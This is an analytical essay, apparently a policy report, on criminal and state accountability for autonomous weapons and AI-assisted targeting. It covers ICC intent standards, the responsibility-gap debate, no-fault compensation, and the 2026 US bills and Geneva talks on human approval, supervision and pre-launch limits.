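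An approver who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier intends to launch a missile but not to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required state of mind. The article's text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless approver may lack the intent for this crime.

Many approvers would take a risk without malice but with some awareness of the danger. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC's reading of Article 30, reaffirmed in the Katanga case, excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis* (foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk). However, in the Galić case, which concerned attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

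Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, has argued that the ICC's requirement of intent should be read to include some kinds of risk-taking. But according to the institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), Bo also found that this reading would often not be enough to hold someone responsible when they work with a machine, because the machine changes what they perceive. A person has to notice a risk to accept it, and a display that presents its output as certain may hide the risk. Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021) also describes a gap in responsibility, both when an algorithm acts and when a person relies on one.

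### One strike and three approvers

Suppose a drone classifies a vehicle as a troop carrier with a score of 0.93. An operator approves the strike, but the vehicle is a bus, and the missile kills twenty people on board. The operator's guilt depends on what they knew when they approved it.

If the operator recognised the bus and approved the attack anyway, the approval was a war crime. A record showing that the operator zoomed in on passengers at the windows would be strong evidence that the operator recognised it. A superior who learned of the crime and did nothing could also be guilty, and the state would be responsible.

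Suppose instead that the picture was blurred, and a patrol had reported buses evacuating people along that road. The operator read the report but approved the attack after three seconds without looking again. Under the ICC's reading of Article 30, the operator would probably be acquitted, because they knew only that the vehicle might be a bus. The Galić standard could support a conviction, and a military court might punish neglect of duty under national law. If the operator committed no crime, the superior cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. The state would still probably have breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

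In the hardest case, a careful operator approved the attack because the display was misleading. Dust hid the windows, the outline looked right, and a second source matched because it drew on the same data. This operator is not guilty of a war crime. The record helps to prove that, which matters because accountability also includes protecting people from unfair blame.

Even the state may have a defence here. West stresses that it cannot disown its weapon for behaving unpredictably, but the state is responsible only if the attack also breached one of its obligations. An honest mistake after every feasible check may not breach the duty to verify targets. The inquiry would then have to examine decisions made before the attack. If testers knew that a score of 0.93 meant a 58% chance, and the army fielded the display uncorrected, it would be hard to argue that the state had taken every feasible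 precaution.

### The responsibility gap

Without an operator, a commander would launch the drone and it would strike the bus by itself. Some writers think that nobody could then fairly answer for the deaths.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues on philosophical grounds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual how it will behave, so control, and therefore responsibility, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. But no manual can fully describe a machine that changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole on a route that neither its operator nor its programmer chose.

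Matthias considers something like approval in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for places without experts. Matthias writes that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. That is less true of weapons, because drones can search far more ground than an operator could, and they remain useful when one operator reviews the targets they nominate. The objection does apply where jamming cuts the operator off from the drones.

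Matthias's argument fits weapons that keep learning in the field. If a model is fixed before use, the commander can use test results as a rough manual, because they show how often the model errs in particular conditions. The responsibility gap returns when the commander sends the weapon into untested conditions.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because anything less treats the enemy "like vermin". In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Its designers may have warned of its limits, and they cannot predict what a machine that learns will choose. Its commander's orders do not determine its choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that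 no one can fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons would be unethical.

That conclusion assumes a machine that makes choices in a much stronger sense than today's weapons do. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is autonomous only in being somewhat unpredictable may resemble long-range artillery. An officer who fires artillery takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. A drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is closer to the stray shell than to the aircraft in the example.

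Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armies to drop the approval step. A version of the problem arises even with approval. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should answer for the attack.

Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion through criminal law. A commander might have no warning that the weapon would attack civilians, might be unable to stop it in time, and could not punish it afterwards. Operators and programmers could each blame the other. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) also argues that when roles are divided, no single actor can definitively be held responsible. But several people can each be guilty of their own part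 in a crime, so divided roles do not necessarily prevent convictions.

### The person who decides to use the weapon

*Losing Humanity* made an earlier version of this argument, and Schmitt replied that someone can be responsible for an attack even if nobody controls that particular attack. He argued that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed. Commanders who order such an attack, or who know about it and fail to act, are guilty too.

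This is convincing for gross misuse, but it is less clear what follows when a weapon usually distinguishes correctly and sometimes fails. The Rome Statute also has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so ICC prosecutors would have to charge another crime, such as directing an attack against civilians.

The error rate and the scale of the mission may then matter a great deal. In the six-hour mission described earlier, six hundred civilian vehicles passed through the area. If the drone had a 2% chance of wrongly matching each vehicle, and the errors were independent, the chance of no wrong matches would be less than one in 100,000 (0.98^600). A commander who knew those figures and set no other safeguard would know that the mission was practically certain to endanger civilians. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrong match falls to about 45%. That is a serious risk,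 but a wrong match would not be a consequence that "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

A commander with good test data could therefore know more about the harm a mission would cause than a deceived approver knows about the harm from attacking one bus. A court might not, however, treat practically certain errors as an intentional attack on civilians. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

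The people who tested and fielded the drone could also be responsible, for example if they hid results showing that it attacked buses. Prosecutors would have to prove what these people knew and connect that knowledge to a strike that might come years later. Bo says the law has not settled when programmers and weapons reviewers can be guilty, and that an opaque model may make it impossible to trace the cause of a strike.

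West considers worries about an accountability gap "overblown". He argues that accountability depends mainly on whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it for a proper and lawful use, and responded properly if it malfunctioned or someone misused it, rather than on where a person stands in the loop. West says a commander who failed in any of these is liable if a war crime follows. That conclusion seems hasty, because failing to understand a weapon may be negligent but does not prove the intent that Article 30 requires. West also accepts that an unforeseeable software error may leave no individual guilty, in which case the state has to answer for it.

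Another reply is that soldiers make honest mistakes too. As Bo recounts, Heller thinks a gap matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers, and expects accurate weapons to make fewer mistakes. Bo objects that armies should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. What officials call a mistake may result from a series of avoidable failures, and software adds more places where they can occur.

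*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harm can be foreseeable in kind even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen. On this reasoning, an organisation that deploys a machine known to exceed its instructions cannot escape civil liability just because it did not foresee the particular incident. That could support a negligence claim, but it does not make carelessness a war crime.

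### Blaming the nearest person

Approval could also make the wrong person answerable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites Elish's work on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but responsibility stayed mainly with the pilot. Bo sees a similar tendency in some accidents involving self-driving cars.

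An operator who approves two hundred nominations in a shift is in a similar position. Other people chose the model, designed the display and decided how many nominations one person should handle. If an inquiry examines only the operator's approval, an approval rule will protect those people from scrutiny. To judge the operator fairly, investigators also need to know how long the operator had to decide, what information was missing, and what usually happened to operators who refused.

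So far, though, military cases have more often ended with nobody taking the blame. American investigators found no violations in either the Tornado or the Kabul case. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who explain that staff who estimate civilian casualties may feel their commander pushed them towards an unrealistic figure, while the commander may believe the information was sound. With an approval step, the operator can also blame the software, and superiors can blame the operator.

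### Making the state pay without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, writes that the laws of war have a "built-in accountability gap". Under these laws, some civilian deaths are neither a crime nor a breach of duty, so the victims have no right to compensation. Crootof therefore proposes a system of "war torts", modelled on the part of domestic law that makes people pay for harm they cause. States would have to pay for civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts in war, even if nobody proved that an individual was at fault.

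*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) lists Crootof's proposal beside work by Magdalena Pacholska, who argues that the law of state responsibility already covers autonomous weapons. The two approaches differ most in the case of the deceived operator. Existing law requires a breach, which a careful army may not have committed. Under Crootof's proposal, the state would owe compensation because its missile killed twenty civilians, even without a breach.

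States sometimes pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. A legal duty to pay would give families a claim that did not depend on diplomacy. Families now have few alternatives. Human Rights Watch notes that the American military is immune from lawsuits over its wartime combat activities, and that its contractors have similar protection.

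Human Rights Watch objects to no-fault schemes because compensation does not condemn or punish anyone. This is a good reason to keep criminal law alongside these schemes, but not to reject them. A greater difficulty is that states would have to accept a duty to pay compensation and let someone enforce it.

If a state had to pay for civilian harm whether or not a person had approved the attack, it would still have a reason to use approvers wherever they prevented enough harm to justify their cost, and to find out where they did not.

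### Records in place of approval

Suppose an army drops approval of each attack but names an officer for each launch. The officer signs for the type of target, the area and the duration, and confirms that they have read the test results and reports of earlier errors. The drone records its pictures, scores and software version, and investigators examine every suspected mistake. West supports several similar measures, including reviews after operations and documents that the military's own specialists can audit. Commanders already have a duty to investigate suspected violations by their subordinates.

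For some purposes, these records would be more useful than a log of approvals. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about others of the same make. It should if all the drones run the same fixed model, because if one mistakes a snow-covered bus for a troop carrier, the others would classify the same picture the same way. Investigators can also run the picture through the model again to check the result. If a drone keeps learning, they would need a copy of its model from the moment of the attack, and the result might not apply to other drones.

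A commander who has received such a report would find it harder to plead ignorance after another launch in snow, and the state would find it harder to argue that it had taken every feasible precaution. This would be true even if nobody had approved the individual attacks.

A loitering drone destroys its own memory when it hits the target. If it had no radio link, investigators may have only the launch record and a crater. Approving each attack requires a link that sends the drone's picture to the operator, so that evidence survives. An army could make drones transmit their last pictures without asking for approval, but both methods fail when the enemy jams the link.

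Investigators also need access to the approval records. Human Rights Watch points out that prosecuting commanders usually requires the state's cooperation and internal military evidence. Approval logs present the same problem, because an army that keeps them secret can identify the operator who approved a strike without letting the victims' families know who it was.

Naming an officer would at least ensure that one person could not claim the launch was someone else's decision. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents, including autonomous weapons, to identified legal persons. They argue that current technical systems can show that a machine had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. For military use, they discuss an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command.

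However, a signature does not prove criminal intent. An officer who relied on honestly reported but misleading test results is in much the same position as the deceived operator. The essay *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues for imputing accountability when no individual can be held responsible and investigators cannot reliably reconstruct events. Imputed accountability might justify removing an officer from command or making a government pay compensation, but it would be a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

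Records of this kind could therefore provide much of the accountability expected from approval, especially for commanders and states. An approval log adds evidence about one person's decision on one target, which is most useful for catching an operator who knowingly approves an unlawful attack and for clearing one who was misled by the display.

### Whether accountability deters violations

According to Harvard Law School's summary of *Mind the Gap*, a lack of accountability means "no deterrence of future crimes". If so, requiring approval might make attacks more lawful even when the approver catches few errors, because people who expect to answer for their decisions would take more care.

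The evidence that the threat of prosecution deters soldiers from breaking the laws of war is weak. Human Rights Watch relies on a treatise by the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who writes that deterrence is "assumed to work" because rational people weigh the costs of breaking rules against the benefits. Shelton also reports that more certain consequences correlate with fewer offences. But this finding concerns offences in general, and a correlation does not show how soldiers would respond to the threat of prosecution.

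Bo notes that criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are scarce, so if deterrence depends on the certainty of punishment, it is weak at present. A recorded approval could make punishment for deliberate crimes more likely, but it cannot deter an honest mistake, because the person making it does not know there is anything to avoid.

Between those extremes, fear of punishment may make operators look more carefully, or it may only make them refuse more often. Take the invented approver from earlier, who stopped 60% of unlawful nominations and refused 5% of lawful ones. Suppose this fear raises those figures to 80% and 25%. Out of 1,000 nominations, 50 of them unlawful, the approver now stops 40 unlawful attacks instead of 30, but also refuses about 238 lawful ones instead of 48. If each unlawful attack stopped spares four civilians, approval now reduces casualties only if each refusal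 of a lawful attack leads to fewer than about 0.67 extra casualties on average, compared with about 2.5 before.

Commanders and designers can do more than operators to prevent honest mistakes, because they control the operators' workload, the display and the choice of weapon. A prompt inquiry after each suspected error, with the power to withdraw a faulty weapon model from use or relieve a careless commander, might influence them more than a remote chance of trial. The inquiry would need good records and independent investigators, whether or not a person had approved the attack.

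## What governments require and propose

Rules on autonomous weapons can require human approval of each attack, human supervision with the power to veto an attack, limits set before launch, or testing and senior review before soldiers receive the weapon. Official texts in late 2026 mostly rely on supervision, limits and review, but politicians still tend to describe these texts as if they required a person to authorise every lethal strike.

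The earlier six-hour mission, in which nobody looks at a vehicle before the drone strikes it, is a convenient test.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this standard lacks a clear definition.

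The standard does not specify who must judge, what they must judge, or when. Both a commander who studies the area for a day before launching the drone and an operator who examines each vehicle exercise judgment over the use of force. In 2018 American officials said at the international talks in Geneva that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. The directive therefore permits the six-hour mission if the drone has passed its reviews.

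The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for instructions.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The second exemption is based on the assumption that an operator's choice makes a weapon safe enough. If operators approve nearly everything the software proposes, the approval step could let a poor model reach soldiers with less scrutiny, though it would still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

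The directive remained in force in mid-2026, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress and can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. People also disagree about the directive's terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions.

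Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In March 2026 the Pentagon cut off the AI company Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its technology for fully autonomous targeting, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. The Pentagon wants suppliers to let it use their technology for "all lawful purposes". Under such contracts, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy restrict how a weapon may use a supplier's model.

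### Slotkin's bill and its waiver

In the same month, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), describes a ban on "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization". The bill itself bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

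That adds supervision to the directive's standard. The addition suggests that somebody has to watch the weapon, so a drone hunting for targets out of radio contact would probably breach the ban, while a supervised drone probably would not, even if nobody authorised each strike. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined could make the law meaningless. His claim is a little too strong, since "supervision" must require something, but a court or inspector would struggle to say how much.

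The secretary of defence could waive the ban for a particular weapon for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon's likelihood of departing from the commander's intent is no higher than the "documented error rate of trained human operators" doing the same job in the same conditions.

So the waiver does compare the weapon with people, much as Heller proposed, but it has several weaknesses:

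- A result can match the commander's intent and still be unlawful. If a commander wants every vehicle on a refugee route destroyed, a drone that destroys them all has made no errors by this measure.
- The comparison needs records of operators' errors, and Bo noted that such statistics are lacking for soldiers.
- The bill does not say how sure the secretary must be. A drone that passes 50 trials without an error has an observed error rate of zero, but its true rate could be nearly 6%, with 95% confidence.
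- The weapon only has to do as well as people working without it. An army could obtain a waiver for a drone that would make far fewer mistakes if somebody approved its attacks.

The secretary would have five days after issuing a waiver to tell Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that Congress should instead have to vote before the military uses such a weapon, as Gillibrand's bill would require.

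### Gillibrand's ban and its exceptions

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. With some exceptions, the bill would not let the Pentagon "develop, procure, field, or employ an autonomous weapon system".

The broadest exception covers semi-autonomous weapons. Their software may find possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank them and choose when to fire, but the operator must select the target or "specific target group". The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) says the bill takes its distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons from Directive 3000.09.

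How much this requires depends on what counts as a group. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, also introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, defines the same term so that a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a particular model of tank is not. An officer could therefore select the column of twelve vehicles in one decision, but not every matching vehicle in the area for six hours. The definition partly limits what one decision can cover, which Roff and Moyes's undefined "attack" failed to do, and it does so without specifying a time or distance.

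Gillibrand's bill would make the six-hour mission illegal and require the drone to wait for an operator to select each vehicle or column. This is close to approval of each attack, but the weapon may still choose when to fire. An operator could select a troop carrier at 9:00 and the drone could strike it at 9:20, after thirty people had sat down beside it. The bill requires limits on the time and area in which the Pentagon may use each type of weapon, but it sets no expiry time for an operator's selection.

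The bill is stricter than the others about weapons that can switch modes. Under it, a weapon does not qualify as semi-autonomous if it has any mode in which it is meant to attack by itself. A sentry gun that usually waits for a human command but also has an automatic setting would therefore need another exception.

One of those exceptions would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The bill allows supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons attack "materiel targets". That term excludes individuals but includes military aircraft, with or without people inside. A battery could automatically fire at anything its computer classified as an incoming missile, and the operators could only veto the attack.

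For any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need permission from Congress. It would have to explain in its request why a weapon with a person in the loop could not do the job, and how the new one would comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions, and the permission would lapse after three years.

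The bill also covers software that only recommends targets for lethal attack, such as the Maven Smart System. An under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve such software before it is deployed. The people responsible for its use would need training, access to the basis for its recommendations where technically feasible, and the practical ability to stop it. Such software may do as much to determine who is killed as an autonomous drone does, but a law limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

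The Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) objects that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate they consider beyond human capacity. But that capacity depends on the number of reviewers. Even if the engineers mean 5,000 targets a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that can pay for 5,000 strikes a day can probably pay for that many reviewers too, although trained staff officers are scarce and might resent the work.

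### Schiff's limits on time, area and targets

Under Schiff's bill, which he calls the HALO Act, one decision could cover many attacks, because the bill requires an accountable commander for "each engagement or class of engagements". Its wording still sounds like the strictest of all, since a designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

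The designated commander may also be far from the fighting, because the bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Roff and Moyes wanted someone much closer to the attack to make the judgment. Designating a senior officer makes it harder for senior officers to blame their subordinates, but it adds little to the chance that somebody will notice the bus.

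The HALO Act's main practical effect would come from limits set before launch. Every weapon it covers would have to finish its attacks within a set time and area, and only against a set group of possible targets. The weapon would have to stop if it could not stay within these limits, and it could not widen them by itself. The six-hour mission could go ahead under these limits.

Another clause, which deals with jamming, says that a drone that loses its link must not select and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The clause mentions general classes of target as well as individual ones, so it could mean that a drone may keep finding and attacking targets of any class its operator chose before the link failed, such as a model of troop carrier. If Schiff wants to prevent this, the clause should say that the drone may attack only the particular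 objects an operator has selected.

The HALO Act also exempts defences against incoming munitions where the time available is "insufficient to allow for individual human authorization of each engagement". This wording implies that individual authorisation is otherwise expected, but no other clause requires it. The exemption applies only if the defence would not foreseeably kill or seriously injure anyone. Read literally, it also covers "unmanned aircraft systems" under the same conditions, although the drafters may have meant defences against them.

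The bill would allow tests of a weapon to include tests of its operators, to see whether they have enough time to judge and can reject the machine's suggestions. An army would learn from such tests how many errors its approvers catch, but the bill leaves the Pentagon to decide whether to include them. The bill would also require records of the data behind each choice of target and of what the operator did.

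Unlike Gillibrand's proposal, it exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, so most of its requirements might not apply to software that proposes thousands of targets to human officers.

### The House bill and its second source

In July, Representatives Tom Barrett, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House. Beyer said in the announcement that a human decision-maker would always remain in the loop (Office of Congressman Barrett, *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight*, 2026).

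The bill requires less. It lists "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" as alternatives. The requirement applies to "any decision to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose", which could mean the decision to launch the drone. A commander who authorised the six-hour mission and had someone watch it could claim to have complied.

For five years after enactment, the bill's more demanding rule would require a commander or operator to verify "any target" using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If "any target" means each vehicle the drone is about to hit, the drone would have to report the vehicle and wait for verification, so the rule would work like approval of each attack. The rule would add much less if the commander could verify a type of target at launch.

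The wording has other problems. The phrase about artificial intelligence may apply only to "data", in which case a second AI system might count as "a secondary source". A source "not exclusively" generated by AI could also be mostly generated by it, such as a report that software wrote and an analyst skimmed.

A second source helps only when it does not share the first one's mistake. If, for example, it relied on the same faulty information in 30% of unlawful nominations and exposed 90% of the rest, it would catch 63% of all unlawful nominations (0.7 × 0.9). Intelligence reports did not expose the mistakes behind the strikes on the girls' school in Iran and the car in Kabul.

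The bill exempts American missile defences and other defences against missiles, munitions "or other weapons" used against American forces. The Patriot would be exempt, so the rule would not have applied when Patriots shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. Under a broad reading, "other weapons" might even include an artillery piece firing at American troops, and a drone sent to destroy it might count as a defence.

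Within a year, the Pentagon would have to report how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The report would show some drawbacks of human oversight, but not whether the prevented attacks would have been lawful. Congress therefore could not tell useful refusals from wrongful ones or judge whether the procedures had reduced harm.

### The Senate committee's framework and the defence act

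None of these bills is likely to pass by itself. Congress usually enacts such rules through the defence act it has to pass each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 fiscal year act in June 2026 and advanced it by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's reviews into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, which Senator Mark Kelly proposed in the U.S. Senate in 2026. The Arms Control Association lists further requirements that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon have a fail-safe for manual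 control and record how it selected its targets.

Most of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate. It would set a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy", subject to continuous human oversight. People would have to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons and be able to deactivate them. They would not have to approve each attack beforehand, so the six-hour mission would be allowed if somebody kept watch.

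In their bill, Coons and Reed try to define the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but with little success. They set two levels, Level 1 for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 for those that pose a moderate or high risk. These levels classify weapons by danger without specifying what a person should do differently at each.

Another clause would exempt some weapons from continuous monitoring. The secretary of defence would first have to find, after a full review, that the weapon is "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. Any one of Congress's defence committees could then object within 30 days.

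This is a better comparison than the one in Slotkin's waiver because it compares a weapon without a supervisor to weapons with one. If supervision made the results worse, as Hua fears it might, the clause would let the Pentagon drop supervision. But the supervised weapons could be older and less accurate, so a new drone might pass because it has a better camera. Testers would have to run the same drone with and without a supervisor to measure the supervisor's effect. The bill also would not require repeated review or operational testing of an exempt weapon, even though nobody would be supervising it.

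The committee's draft would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Inquiries now mostly examine attacks that went wrong. If the register included operators' last-second refusals to approve attacks, it could begin to show how often approvers prevent mistakes. However, the office that would oversee testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a lighter measure, an amendment that would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. Barrett's amendment to ban AI from independently using offensive lethal force did not reach the House floor.

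The Senate's version then stalled in July, when a motion to start debating it failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 that such motions normally need. On 8 December a new House text was ready for introduction as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, named after the chairman of the House committee. Its parts on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. The act was still a bill at that point, and the committee's framework would become law only if the version both chambers passed included it.

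The table sorts the American texts by their main demand and applies each to the six-hour mission.

| Text | Operative words | Main demand | Could the drone strike without approval of each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Testing and senior review | Yes, after review |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Supervision | Probably, if someone watches it |
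| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, with exceptions | An operator selects each target or group | No, unless Congress approves the weapon |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Limits set before launch, and senior review | Yes, within the limits |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs) | "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" | Any of the three, plus a second source for five years | Unclear, because the bill does not say when to verify a target |
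| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | "appropriate levels of human judgment and consistently monitor" | Supervision with a veto, and senior review | Yes, if someone monitors it or it qualifies for the exemption |
| Senate committee's defence bill | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Supervision with a veto, and senior review | Probably, if someone supervises it |

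### The Geneva talks

Governments have not agreed on any binding international rule specific to autonomous weapons. They discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts particular weapons. The parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The convention's group of experts has spent several years on a draft text. The version under discussion in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, such as limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks. The draft does not require human approval of each attack. Like the American directive, it lets the required control vary with the circumstances.

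At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty but did not get one because the United States, Russia and some other military powers opposed it, according to Jurist. Instead, the group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

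The positions differ as much over legal form as over control:

- The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. It has also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states.
- China proposed in 2022 to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. They are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.
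- Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Britain has preferred to apply existing law rather than negotiate a new treaty.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

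China's list is the only one of these that includes learning, but it would ban very little if a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable. It would not cover a drone with an off switch, or one whose makers froze its model before use.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC, which wants strict limits rather than approval of every attack, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. Both views are reasonable, because the new mandate gets governments to write a text, which ten years of talks had not achieved, but a government that dislikes the result can still refuse to make it binding.

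Even a binding protocol might not settle whether a human must approve each attack. If the final text keeps a phrase such as "context-appropriate", one state could read it as requiring that approval, and another as requiring only that operators launch the weapon carefully.

### Which failures each kind of rule could prevent

*Approval of each attack* gives somebody a chance to see what is in front of the weapon. It could save the thirty people beside the troop carrier, who arrived after the commander's decision, and it prevents an attack if the operator is asleep or the link fails. It would not catch an error that the operator can't see on the display either, and it would not have helped in Kabul, where people misidentified the target for eight hours. It also leads to wrongful refusals, which the other rules mostly avoid.

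How much a law requiring human approval would improve compliance depends on what each approval covers and what the operator can see, and most of the American bills barely address either. Gillibrand's bill comes closest, because it ties each decision to a particular target or group and requires access to the basis for significant recommendations.

*Supervision with a veto* works best against obvious malfunctions that last long enough for somebody to react, such as a drone that attacks one bus after another, and less well against a single mistaken strike. Suppose a supervisor watches twelve drones in turn, for five seconds each, and a drone takes twenty seconds to dive. If nothing alerts the supervisor, the chance of seeing any part of the dive is about 42% (25 seconds out of every 60), and sometimes that would be too late to stop it. With four drones, the supervisor would see part of every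 dive. A law that requires supervision should therefore limit how many weapons one person may supervise, but none of these American bills does.

*Limits set before launch* work without a radio link or an attentive operator, so they are the most useful rule when an enemy jams communications. In the earlier example, the drone wrongly matched about twelve civilian vehicles in six hours. Limiting the mission to thirty minutes would reduce the average to one. A cap of two strikes would allow at most two mistaken attacks, however badly the model performed.

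Limits on area, time and number of strikes cannot protect an ambulance that drives through the permitted area during the permitted time. They also prevent some lawful attacks, because a drone that is allowed two strikes and uses both on decoys must ignore a tank that appears later. Their effect also depends on how strict they are. The HALO Act requires a time limit but sets no maximum, so a commander could comply by setting a limit of six hours or six days.

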